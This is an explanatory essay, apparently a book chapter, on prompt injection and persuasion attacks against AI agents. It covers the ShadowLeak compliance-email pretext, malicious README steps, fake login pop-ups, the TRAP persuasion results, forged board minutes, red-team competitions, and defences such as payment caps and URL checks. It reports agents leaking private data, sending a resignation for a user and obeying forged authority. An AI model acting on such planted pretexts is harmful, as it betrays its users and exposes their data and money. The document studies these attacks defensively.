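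A pretext gives the agent a false belief about what its task requires. The clerk wants the assistant to deal with the post, which includes reconciling the supplier's invoices. If the assistant believes that reconciliation requires uploading the records to the portal, it will reasonably conclude that it should upload them. It is still pursuing the clerk's goal and its reasoning is valid, but it starts from a false premise about the procedure. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, classes false premises separately from attacks that offer the model a reward or appeal to its duty to help. It groups them with invented obstacles that make the attacker's step look correct.

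Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse requests that look harmful and to ignore instructions unrelated to the user's task. Version 5 doesn't clearly fit either description, because companies often send payment records to auditors and reconciliation is part of the clerk's request. To notice the problem, the assistant would have to consider who is asking for the records and who would receive them.

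As with the exemption in version 4, the agent could dismiss the step because a supplier doesn't set the company's procedures. A false step is harder to dismiss when the document's author normally does set the procedure. For example, a website decides whether its visitors must log in, and an installation guide tells the reader which commands to run.

### The email that OpenAI published

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI published most of an email that outside researchers had used to attack ChatGPT in 2025. In the tests, the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a process for new employees using "deep research", a mode in which it reads many sources and writes a report. The attack worked 50% of the time.

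The email begins with a reference to a recent meeting where the recipient supposedly raised the subject, so it seems to continue work already under way. ChatGPT has no record of the meeting, but that isn't a warning sign, because assistants usually don't have records of their users' meetings.

The text then lists three routine office tasks. Two are harmless and play no part in the theft. The third is to find an employee's name and address, which is normal in personnel work but also prepares the data for the attacker.

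The email then claims that the assistant is authorised to process employee profiles as part of the task. Only the user or the employer could give that permission, so the assistant should disregard the claim. The sender includes it because a cautious agent might otherwise ask whether it has permission.

The attacker tells the agent to send the data to an official-sounding compliance service that the attacker controls. An agent that would refuse to send someone's home address to a stranger may submit it for a compliance check. The user had also asked ChatGPT to check every source that could supply information, which helped the attacker because opening one more page could look like what the user wanted.

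The email addresses the assistant directly and contains instructions for it, so it combines the pretext of version 5 of the supplier's letter with the visible order of version 2. It differs from version 3, which is a pure lie.

OpenAI's example is also known as ShadowLeak. Radware, the security company that found the flaw, published a write-up called *ShadowLeak* that includes the same email text and user request that OpenAI printed. OpenAI's post credits external security researchers without naming them. In Radware's demonstration, the user didn't have to click anything, and the stolen data went out from OpenAI's servers, where the user's employer couldn't monitor it.

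OpenAI reports a 50% success rate, while Radware's final version succeeded every time in repeated tests. Neither company says how many tests it ran. A shorter advisory, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), says that a simple instruction with a plain web address worked roughly half the time, and that urgency and an official-looking address improved the rate considerably. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable variant the next day, so OpenAI's figure may refer to an earlier version. But the email OpenAI printed already contains the compliance story, so this explanation is uncertain.

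Radware's account also suggests that a convincing story wasn't enough. The company's first email openly told the agent to send the data, and the agent refused. Another version claimed that a user had asked for the transfer, and the agent noticed the inconsistency and refused again. The agent could compare that claim with the user's real request, but it had no such record of the office's procedures.

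Radware reports that it was relatively easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but much harder to get the agent to open an unfamiliar address and attach personal data. The researchers revised the email after each failure, as an adaptive attacker would. In the final version, they blamed failed attempts on the connection and included a step that disguised the data, supposedly to protect it. The disguise helped the data get past technical restrictions, so the 100% success rate doesn't measure persuasion alone.

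An attacker could hide these instructions from the employee with tiny or white text. Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails but considers this far less effective when an attacker manipulates a trusted agent into acting on their behalf. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. In the 2026 post, OpenAI says that the agent refuses most attacks of this kind and that the company has added a check on outgoing data for the rest.

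A text can lead an assistant to act without addressing it. In EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an attacker's email could make the assistant leak company data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the email got past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions because the instructions seemed to be meant for the human recipient. CommandSans, another defense, also leaves instructions addressed to people in place. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and reported no known exploitation of it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

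### Harmful steps in installation guides

Kao and colleagues tested filters on hostile installation guides and also measured how often an agent obeyed the guides. They used 500 README files, the guides that accompany software projects, with added instructions to send a private file elsewhere. In the main experiments, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the guides to install the software. An attempt counted as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, and the success rate reached 85% in some conditions.

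The researchers phrased the harmful step as a plain order, a suggestion, a request on behalf of the team, or a company policy. The plain order worked best. Suggestions led to more refusals, and the agent tended to skip them because they looked optional. Team requests and policies had moderate success.

Radware's plain order, by contrast, failed completely. This may be because the step has to suit the document. One more order is unremarkable in an installation guide, but an email that tells its reader to send away an employee's address is unusual and needs a story to explain it. This is only a guess, since nobody has tested the same order in both kinds of document and the agents also differed.

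The type of action mattered too. When the harmful step was in the guide itself, the agent uploaded the private file in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one of seven. Kao and colleagues think models have learned to treat email as risky but are less careful about uploads. Seven trials are too few for precise rates, but the gap was also wide when the step was on a page one, two or three links away from the guide. Uploads succeeded in all seven trials at both one and two links, and less often at greater depths. The researchers suggest that one level of linking makes the agent less cautious, while deeper nesting makes it more cautious.

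A model may also recognise a harmful step when asked about it but follow the same kind of step during a task. In a simulated agent, four models including GPT-4o called a function that would have leaked data in 46% to 79% of trials, depending on the model. When asked directly whether an installation guide was safe, GPT-4o flagged 90% of the guides that contained a harmful step and none of the benign ones. It flagged 30% of the guides that linked to the harmful step instead of containing it. Users who ask an agent to install software usually don't also ask whether the guide is safe.

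Asking the model about a guide wouldn't always have helped, though. When asked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the main experiment, flagged only 30% of the guides with a harmful step in the text and none of the guides that linked to a harmful step. All of these models are now old, and a developer could probably improve on the very short question that Kao and colleagues used.

### False login requests

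A website has similar authority over its own login procedure. Guo and colleagues cloned 80 web pages, including travel, shopping and entertainment pages, and added a pop-up to each that presented logging in as necessary to continue. The login button led to a form they controlled. They gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information on a page, along with invented personal details as background. They counted the attack as successful if an agent entered private details in the form.

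Researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in the same agent software. On average, the agents clicked a false login in 93% of tasks and entered private data in 86%. Each test page obtained data from every model at least once within nine attempts. With GPT-4o in different agent software, the attack succeeded between 68% and 89% of the time.

The attacker in this experiment didn't know the user's task. The false login pop-up only had to suit the page, since a login can seem necessary for almost any task on a website. The attack worked on all five kinds of site, but agents completed the login more often on shopping, travel and entertainment pages, where accounts and reservations are common.

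An agent that is better at finishing tasks can leak more. After clicking the false login, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually completed the form. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 were more likely to stop partway or return to the original task. Their lower leak rates therefore came more from leaving the form unfinished than from detecting the false login.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 86% was due to persuasion. The main tests include no comparison with a plain login form, and an agent that logs in whenever it sees such a form would also fail often. Guo and colleagues had screened the wording with GPT-4o, and the attacker had the strong advantage of controlling the whole page. But the pop-up had a close button, and many tasks of this kind don't require an account. Extra warnings and supervision of the agent's actions reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them.

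### Which kinds of persuasion worked

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of persuasion by varying the appeal while keeping other things similar. They tested agents on clones of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork, planting text in places an outsider could realistically edit, such as a review or the location of a calendar event. Each text came with a button or link to an outside site, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked it.

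The 2026 version of TRAP pairs each of 18 ordinary tasks with each of 35 kinds of planted text, for 630 combinations. Six models each attempted all of them, and 948 of the 3,780 runs, or about 25%, ended in a click.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
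| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Llama's low attack success rate probably doesn't reflect good judgement, given how few ordinary tasks it completed. Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, so the averages are weak evidence about current products. But the experiment shows how different appeals compare on the same tasks.

Each text combined one of five technical tricks with one of seven principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in people. Each principle appeared in 540 runs.

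| Principle | How the text used it | Clicks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Other people completed this step | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency | The agent has done this before | 170 | 31% |
| Reciprocity | The writer will return the favour | 134 | 25% |
| Scarcity | Access will end soon | 130 | 24% |
| Authority | An official notice requires it | 130 | 24% |
| Liking | A friendly, appreciative note | 113 | 21% |
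| Unity | The writer and agent are on the same team | 99 | 18% |

The experiment can't rank reciprocity, scarcity and authority, because with 540 runs each, a rate near 25% has a margin of error of almost four percentage points. Social proof and consistency clearly did better than unity. The experiment also can't show how much persuasion added overall, because it had no neutral text for comparison.

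The technical tricks made about as much difference as the principles. Telling the agent to disregard earlier instructions worked least often, about 15% of the time. Imitating the agent's reasoning steps, giving made-up examples of earlier clicks, and adding strings of odd characters each worked about 30% of the time. Fake reasoning also made false rules more effective in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

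The form of the link mattered even more. On one email task, Korgul and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 46% of attempts with a button and 6% with a hyperlink. The rates were the same for GPT-OSS-120B, and were 66% and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents may have clicked the button more readily because buttons are a normal way to continue on a web page.

Tailoring the text to the user's task also raised the success rate. For two of the tasks, the team changed no more than a fifth of the text, for instance by replacing unspecified content with details of the event. Averaged over the six models, the rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food-delivery task. The test was small, and tailoring never worked on GPT-5 in the food-delivery task. Still, it is some of the most direct evidence that agents are more likely to take a step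 when it seems to belong to the task.

The agents' written reasoning shows how they interpreted some of the pretexts. DeepSeek-R1 decided that a planted button would reveal the contents of an email, so it clicked. Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted false terms and conditions from a supposed administrator as a requirement for reading restaurant reviews. On a related task with friendlier wording, it recognised the text as suspicious and told the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked a link in one run and called it a distraction in another with an identical setup.

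Korgul and colleagues suggest that safety training may prepare models better for friendly manipulation than for official-sounding demands. The overall figures only weakly support this, since authority succeeded 24% of the time and liking 21%. The most effective principle also varied by model. Authority worked best against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, while GPT-5 was more vulnerable to social proof and consistency.

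The result for social proof is surprising, since claims of popular agreement backfired in the medical study and with GPT-4o as a maths grader. In TRAP, however, the planted text said that other users had finished the task by taking this step. That is a claim about how the website works, which may be more useful to an agent deciding how to proceed than a claim that many people hold an opinion.

Appeals to authority had mixed results. A senior clinician's endorsement made false medical advice more persuasive, but citing company policy worked less well than a plain order in the installation guides, and authority was about average in TRAP. The evidence for urgency is weak. Radware's success rate rose after it added urgency, but it also changed the web address, so either change could explain the improvement. In TRAP, warnings that access would soon end were no more effective than average.

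*Call Me a Jerk* (Meincke et al., 2025) compared conversational prompts with and without persuasion, which TRAP did not do. Across 28,000 conversations, it tested whether GPT-4o mini would insult the user or help make a regulated drug. The model complied 72.0% of the time on average when the prompt used one of Cialdini's principles of persuasion, compared with 33.3% for matched prompts that did not. Getting the model to agree to a milder request first was especially effective.

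The people in these conversations were the model's users, whose requests it is supposed to take seriously. It shouldn't give requests in a document the same standing. An attacker also can't get the agent to agree to something small and then ask for more, unless the agent reads a series of documents. In a single document, the attacker can only claim that the agent or its user agreed to something earlier, as with the invented meeting in the ShadowLeak email. The high rate for consistency in TRAP suggests that such a claim can work even when it is false, though this evidence comes from older models.

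### Forged board papers

Forged documents played a large part in deceiving an AI agent during a newsroom trial. In late 2025, Anthropic had an agent built on its Claude models run a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, which published an account of the trial that December. The agent ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers in the office chat. After staff persuaded it to give products away, Anthropic introduced a new version with a second agent as chief executive, meant to keep the business profitable.

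A reporter responded with a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation, and with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and halted for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents and eventually accepted them, and everything in the machine became free.

The forged minutes reported a board decision that the agents would have been right to follow if it had been genuine. A board has authority over a chief executive, so the agents couldn't reject the papers the way an invoice assistant could reject a supplier's claim about the company's accounts. They needed to know whether the board had met. The second agent offered little protection because it believed the same papers.

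The trial was informal, and the staff were trying to break the system. They were also the agent's customers and could argue with it in the chat, so the forged papers may not have been enough on their own to persuade it.

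## Whether better reasoning protects the reader

The agents that ran the vending machine discussed the forged board papers before accepting them. A more capable model might have checked whether the meeting had taken place. Security researchers disagree about whether more capable models will do this reliably.

### Two views of what models lack

OpenAI predicts in its March 2026 post that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering better than a human agent. It gives no evidence for this, and adds that such a model won't always be feasible or cost-effective. It doesn't rely on the prediction, and advises developers to ask what controls a person in the same position should have and to build those.

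Schneier and Raghavan (2026) are more pessimistic about today's models in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security. They argue that several layers of context protect people from manipulation. People have instincts about risk, they remember who has treated them well or badly, and their employers give them procedures and someone to ask. They also have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. A drive-through worker who is asked for the contents of the cash drawer can check with the manager. They say a language model is designed to give an answer, so it will usually decide without checking.

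Schneier and Raghavan also call current models far more gullible than people, and say that flattery, appeals to the crowd and false urgency regularly fool them. The evidence is mixed. Appeals to the crowd, for example, backfired in the medical study but were among the most effective tactics against web agents. People can be gullible too. The participants in Kao and colleagues' study missed the harmful steps in the installation guides, and Schneier and Raghavan describe a caller who posed as a police officer and talked restaurant managers into strip-searching their staff.

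The two positions are partly compatible, because OpenAI is predicting what an ideal model could do, while Schneier and Raghavan are describing existing ones. Schneier and Raghavan say that nobody knows how much of the weakness comes from the design of language models and how much from their training. They attribute overconfidence and eagerness to please to training, which developers can change. But they doubt that better reasoning alone will give models a sense of context, since social norms keep shifting and are hard to reduce to logic.

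Even an ideal model couldn't tell a genuine letter from an identical forgery. But it might recognise that the text can't settle the matter and that a phone call can, which would give it something like the interruption reflex.

### How reasoning can help and harm

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In these steps, a model can compare an action with the user's request. If the assistant reads version 2 of the supplier's letter, which openly orders a payment to the attacker's account, it might write that the clerk asked it to pay the supplier and that this payment would go to someone else. It would then have a good reason to refuse.

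The comparison is less useful when the action does seem to serve the task. Let $A$ be the premise that the supplier has changed its account, and $C$ the conclusion that the money should go to the new one. If $C$ follows from $A$ and from facts the assistant is sure of, then

$$P(C) \ge P(A).$$

A valid argument passes the probability of its premise on to its conclusion, but can't make the premise more likely. A premise that is 97% likely at the start is still 97% likely after a page of flawless deductions. Reasoning changes that figure only if it brings in something new, such as the fact that false notices of this kind are a common fraud.

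Gemma-3-27B reasoned wrongly in this way when it applied a false rule. Step-by-step reasoning also tended to make the maths graders more biased.

An attacker can write text that a model mistakes for its own reasoning. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to test its own models. In one example, it wrote a search result that imitated the target model's chain of thought and cited an invented policy. The model treated this text as its own earlier reasoning and sent simulated user data to the attacker. The chain of thought made the model vulnerable here because the model trusted its own past conclusions more than it would have trusted a web page.

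### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition in late 2025 with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants attempted 271,588 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

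An attempt was one conversation in which a participant tried a planted text on a model. Each scenario had a user's task, a place to plant the text and a harmful action the attacker wanted, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios the attacker had to get the agent to take that action and also give the user a final reply with no sign anything was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted best, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5%. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and against Gemini in all 37. These rates are lower because a successful attack also had to be concealed. Gemini took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but in nearly half of those cases its reply failed the other criteria.

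To test whether more capable models were safer, Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The correlation was weak ($r = -0.31$) and not statistically significant ($p = 0.3$), but with so few models, this neither establishes a link nor rules one out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, more capable models did resist better, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

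The competition provides little evidence about step-by-step reasoning, because the organisers switched it off for every model except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini had the worst result overall and Haiku the worst of the three Claude models, but they differ from the other models in too many ways for this to be evidence against reasoning.

Dziemian and colleagues later ran a more informative test on Kimi K2, replaying 2,449 attacks that had worked on at least one model. With reasoning, 30% still succeeded, compared with 35% without it. The true benefit of reasoning could be larger, since participants had developed some of the attacks against the reasoning version. However, this result comes from only one model.

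Schneier and Raghavan argue that a model can't tell whether it is really working at a restaurant or only playing through a hypothetical case. One result from the competition fits this argument well. The most widely successful group of near-identical texts told the agent that it was in a simulation. These 63 texts, all from one participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### What a success rate of 0.5% implies

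If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and 200 attempts, this gives

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63.$$

If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99.5% of them would more likely than not give way at least once in 200. A low failure rate per attempt therefore doesn't make a model safe, although attempts in practice are far from independent.

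The competition's figures don't fit the formula. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants may have concentrated on particular scenarios, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others.

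Attack texts also differ in how often they work. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Suppose one text in 100 works half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is still 0.5%, and an attacker who tries 200 different texts has a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with about 1% for an attacker who sends the same untested text 200 times. But an attacker who has already found a working text can send it to many companies and expect it to succeed about half the time.

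The 0.5% rate doesn't carry over to ordinary documents either. Most letters that reach an invoice assistant are honest, so reading 200 letters doesn't expose it to 200 attacks. The competitors could also see the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn. They didn't test attackers who build up to a request over several exchanges. They also warn that even a low rate matters for agents that read thousands of outside texts a day.

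The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the Reflection Team, gives the two measures separately for the team's open model, Beam. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Planted instructions rarely worked on any given attempt, but repeated attempts could still find one that worked in most scenarios. The attacker had trained against Claude models, so its results on other models may not be typical.

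### When the attacker reasons better too

Gray Swan has held further rounds, most recently in August 2026. Newer models resist the old attacks much better. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, put the rate below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the organisers had given each developer the attacks on its own models, so developers could train against them. A low rate on known attacks may be weak evidence of how well models resist new ones.

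Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a test around an attacker that adapts. In each of its 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker plants text to make the agent record someone's blood pressure. A model might refuse to leak a password because it recognises the danger, even if it would follow most other planted instructions. Harmless actions present no such danger, so the test measures only whether the model keeps to its user's request.

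The researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models and set all the models to reason at length. A model counted as resisting a scenario only if all of the attacker's attempts failed, up to a limit of 320. The table gives the results against the strongest attacker, which was built on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted within 150 tries | Scenarios resisted within the full budget |
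|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These percentages count whole scenarios, so they aren't comparable with the competition's rates per attempt. If the tries had been independent, succeeding in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries per scenario would imply a success rate of only about 0.09% per try. But they weren't independent, because the attacker learned as it went. It succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13 scenarios within the first 150 tries and in another 21 within the remaining 170, so it was still succeeding in new scenarios as it neared the limit on tries.

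The last three models in the table show that a fixed attack can be misleading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* tested them with one unchanging planted message on a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo. The message succeeded in 0.0% of 949 episodes with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and in 0.1% with GLM-5.3. Part of the contrast comes from the target actions, since the fixed message asked for something harmful.

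Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test, closer to ordinary use, that used AgentDojo's malicious goals with Google's external defences switched on. A version of their attacker built on GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. Attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in nearly every scenario in the main test, but that doesn't mean a deployed agent would be equally easy to exploit.

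Capability helped the attackers as well as the models under attack. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario for 150 tries when the attacker was one of the three Flash models, but not when it faced a copy of itself. The researchers found from the records that the strongest attacker was better at making the target action look necessary for the user's task and at wording its texts so that they didn't arouse suspicion.

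Models become safer only if defenders gain more than attackers from each advance. When each Gemini model attacked itself with up to 150 tries per scenario, 3.6 Flash resisted in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Argon in 87%. Resistance clearly rose after 3.6 Flash, but the later differences are small for a test with 100 scenarios, so there is little sign of steady progress when the attacker improves at the same pace. A company that keeps using an older model is worse off, because attackers can switch to a newer one.

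The test never switched reasoning off, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It did find a drawback when attackers could read the target's chain of thought. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, this access lowered Argon's resistance from 100% to 92% and 3.8 Flash's own resistance as a target from 73% to 61%.

Developers can train models against strong attackers. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for valid attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still completing the user's task. On scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 competition, GPT-Red succeeded in more cases than human testers had. Wallace and colleagues report that it found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and that training with it made GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model so far. These are the company's own results, and the paper says robustness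 "remains far from solved".

### Obeying a text and believing it

All of these tests measure whether an agent carries out an action requested in a planted text, not whether it believes a false statement, such as the account number in version 3 of the supplier's letter. Wallace and colleagues' examples of GPT-Red's training goals are also actions, such as leaking data, running untrusted code and deleting files.

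A model can improve greatly at resisting planted commands without improving as much at rejecting forged data. In Choi and colleagues' tests, an agent built on GPT-5.2 resisted almost every planted command but accepted forged data about half the time. Greater accuracy doesn't reliably protect against false rules either, because these tended to succeed more often on tasks that were easier for models.

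The developers of Beam give their agent a short standing policy to ignore instructions in tool results but allow those results to supply values for the next step, such as a file location or an identifier. On the benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, the policy cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam, and from 43.4% to 1.1% for another open model, Inkling 1T. The policy reduced ordinary usefulness only slightly, but it still allows the agent to take a bank account number from a tool result.

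### Training models to resist persuasion

Developers can also train a model to keep its views when someone argues against them. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory tried this with two Qwen-2.5 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). They took 9,566 records of how people responded to persuasion and had GPT-4o add the reasoning that might lie behind each response. They trained the models on these examples, then had them practise against a persuader and rewarded them for keeping their position on topics where they had a strong opinion.

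Eight other models then tried to change the trained models' opinions. The average shift in opinion fell from 3.56 to 1.34 points (62.36%) for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.29 to 1.68 points (48.94%) for the 32-billion-parameter model. Scores on general tests of coding and science didn't get worse. However, the training rewarded consistency, which a model can achieve by never changing its opinion, and the researchers report no test of whether the models still accepted correction when they were wrong.

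Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) measured that drawback in an earlier study, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two models argue over trivia questions and recorded which replies led to correct answers. They then used the dialogues to train one version only on cases where it should resist persuasion, another only on cases where it should give in, and a third on an equal mixture.

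In the first test, an opponent tried to argue the models into a false answer over several rounds. Judged by this test alone, resistance training looks best. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the misinformation 15.1% of the time after learning only to resist persuasion, compared with 22.7% after balanced training, 60.8% without extra training, and 85.8% after learning only to accept persuasion.

In the next test, however, the researchers asked trivia questions and then challenged each answer by asking whether the model was sure. The original Llama's accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 40.1% because it abandoned many correct answers. The version trained only to resist hardly changed its answers, but its accuracy was 43.9% even before the challenge and varied widely between training runs. The balanced version scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after.

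For the main comparison, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built a set of dialogues in which half the challenges were wrong and half were right. Let $R$ be the share of wrong challenges that a model resists and $A$ the share of right ones that it accepts. If a share $q$ of all challenges is wrong, the model's accuracy is

$$qR + (1-q)A.$$

In the researchers' set, $q$ is one half, so a model scores 50% whether it never changes its answer or always gives in. Averaged over three models, accuracy was 48.9% without extra training and 63.9% after balanced training. Models trained only to resist did poorly because they also rejected true corrections. Balanced training did better than either fixed strategy, but the models still got more than a third of the cases wrong.

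In a company's post, $q$ is much smaller. If three in 100 notices of new bank details are false, an assistant that rejected all 100 would be wrong about 97 of them and would keep sending money to accounts that suppliers had closed. General distrust could also disadvantage careful writers most, if Zhan and colleagues' thin evidence on cautiously worded claims holds up.

Balanced training helped because the models learned to compare how plausible the two answers were and to switch when the new answer seemed likely and their own didn't. This works for trivia, where a model has usually seen something about the subject in training, but it helps little with a supplier's new account number.

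## Limiting what a misled agent can do

A company can decide in advance what its assistant may do with an account number in a supplier's letter, even though neither a filter nor better reasoning can establish whether the number is genuine. A company that does this assumes that some documents will deceive its assistant, and tries to keep the damage small when they do.

### Planning for some attacks to succeed

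In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post describes an attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found. A planted email contained instructions for the browser's agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI trained a new version against attacks like this one, but wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees "challenging".

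Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who thinks hunting for attacks catches obvious failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem. Eriksen wants much clearer limits on what these systems may do.

OpenAI's March 2026 post puts more emphasis on such boundaries. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie, for example by claiming that an earlier refund never arrived, and some may make threats. The employer has rules for this but expects that someone will eventually get around them. Separate software therefore caps each customer's refunds, however convincing the customer is.

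A cap on refunds per customer doesn't limit the total loss when an attacker controls many accounts. Suppose the cap is $50 and an attacker with 1,000 accounts deceives the agent with half of them. The company loses about $25,000. Adding a $2,000 daily limit on all automatic refunds would keep the loss to at most $2,000 a day, whatever the attacker's success rate. An overall limit matters more for AI agents than for human staff because a text that fools one copy of a model will often fool the others.

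David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar position through an older idea, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and so recommends limiting their actions with safeguards that don't rely on a model. Designers should treat every tool the model can use as if an attacker had direct access to it. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the early failures may reveal the attack.

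David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier may submit an invoice but can't release the company's money, so an assistant that has read the supplier's letter could queue the invoice for payment but couldn't pay it.

In *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, The Decoder objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how models handle text that users can't fix. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams.

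This objection is fair for the orders in versions 1 and 2 of the supplier's letter, because only a developer can train a model to ignore them. It is much weaker for the false account number and the false rule, which could also deceive a human clerk. OpenAI's December post does leave some of the responsibility to users, who should check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. The customer-service comparison implies the opposite, because the employer has to set the refund cap.

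### Sources, sinks and web addresses

OpenAI combines this comparison with source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. A source is any way for an attacker to influence a system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attack needs both a source and a sink. For the invoice assistant, the letter is a source, and the tools for making payments and sending files are sinks. The company can't remove the source without ignoring its post, so it has to control what passes from the letter to the tools.

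Opening a web page is a less obvious way to leak data. The agent has to send the page's address to the website, which usually records it, and the address can contain private data. Loading an image also sends an address, so it can leak data without the user noticing.

*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes Safe Url, OpenAI's protection against this. OpenAI runs a crawler that collects public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. Before an agent opens an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If it's there, it existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent can open it. If not, the agent must find another way to continue or the user must approve the link. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites inadequate because many reputable sites forward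 visitors elsewhere, and because the frequent warnings it would cause teach people to click without thinking.

Safe Url doesn't depend on recognising the deception. If the supplier's letter persuaded an agent to put payment records in the address of an "audit portal", the address would be new, so the check would stop the agent or warn the clerk. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an outside researcher who had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023 calls the check a significant improvement, but warns that small amounts of information can still get out and that OpenAI's developers have to remember to use it in every product.

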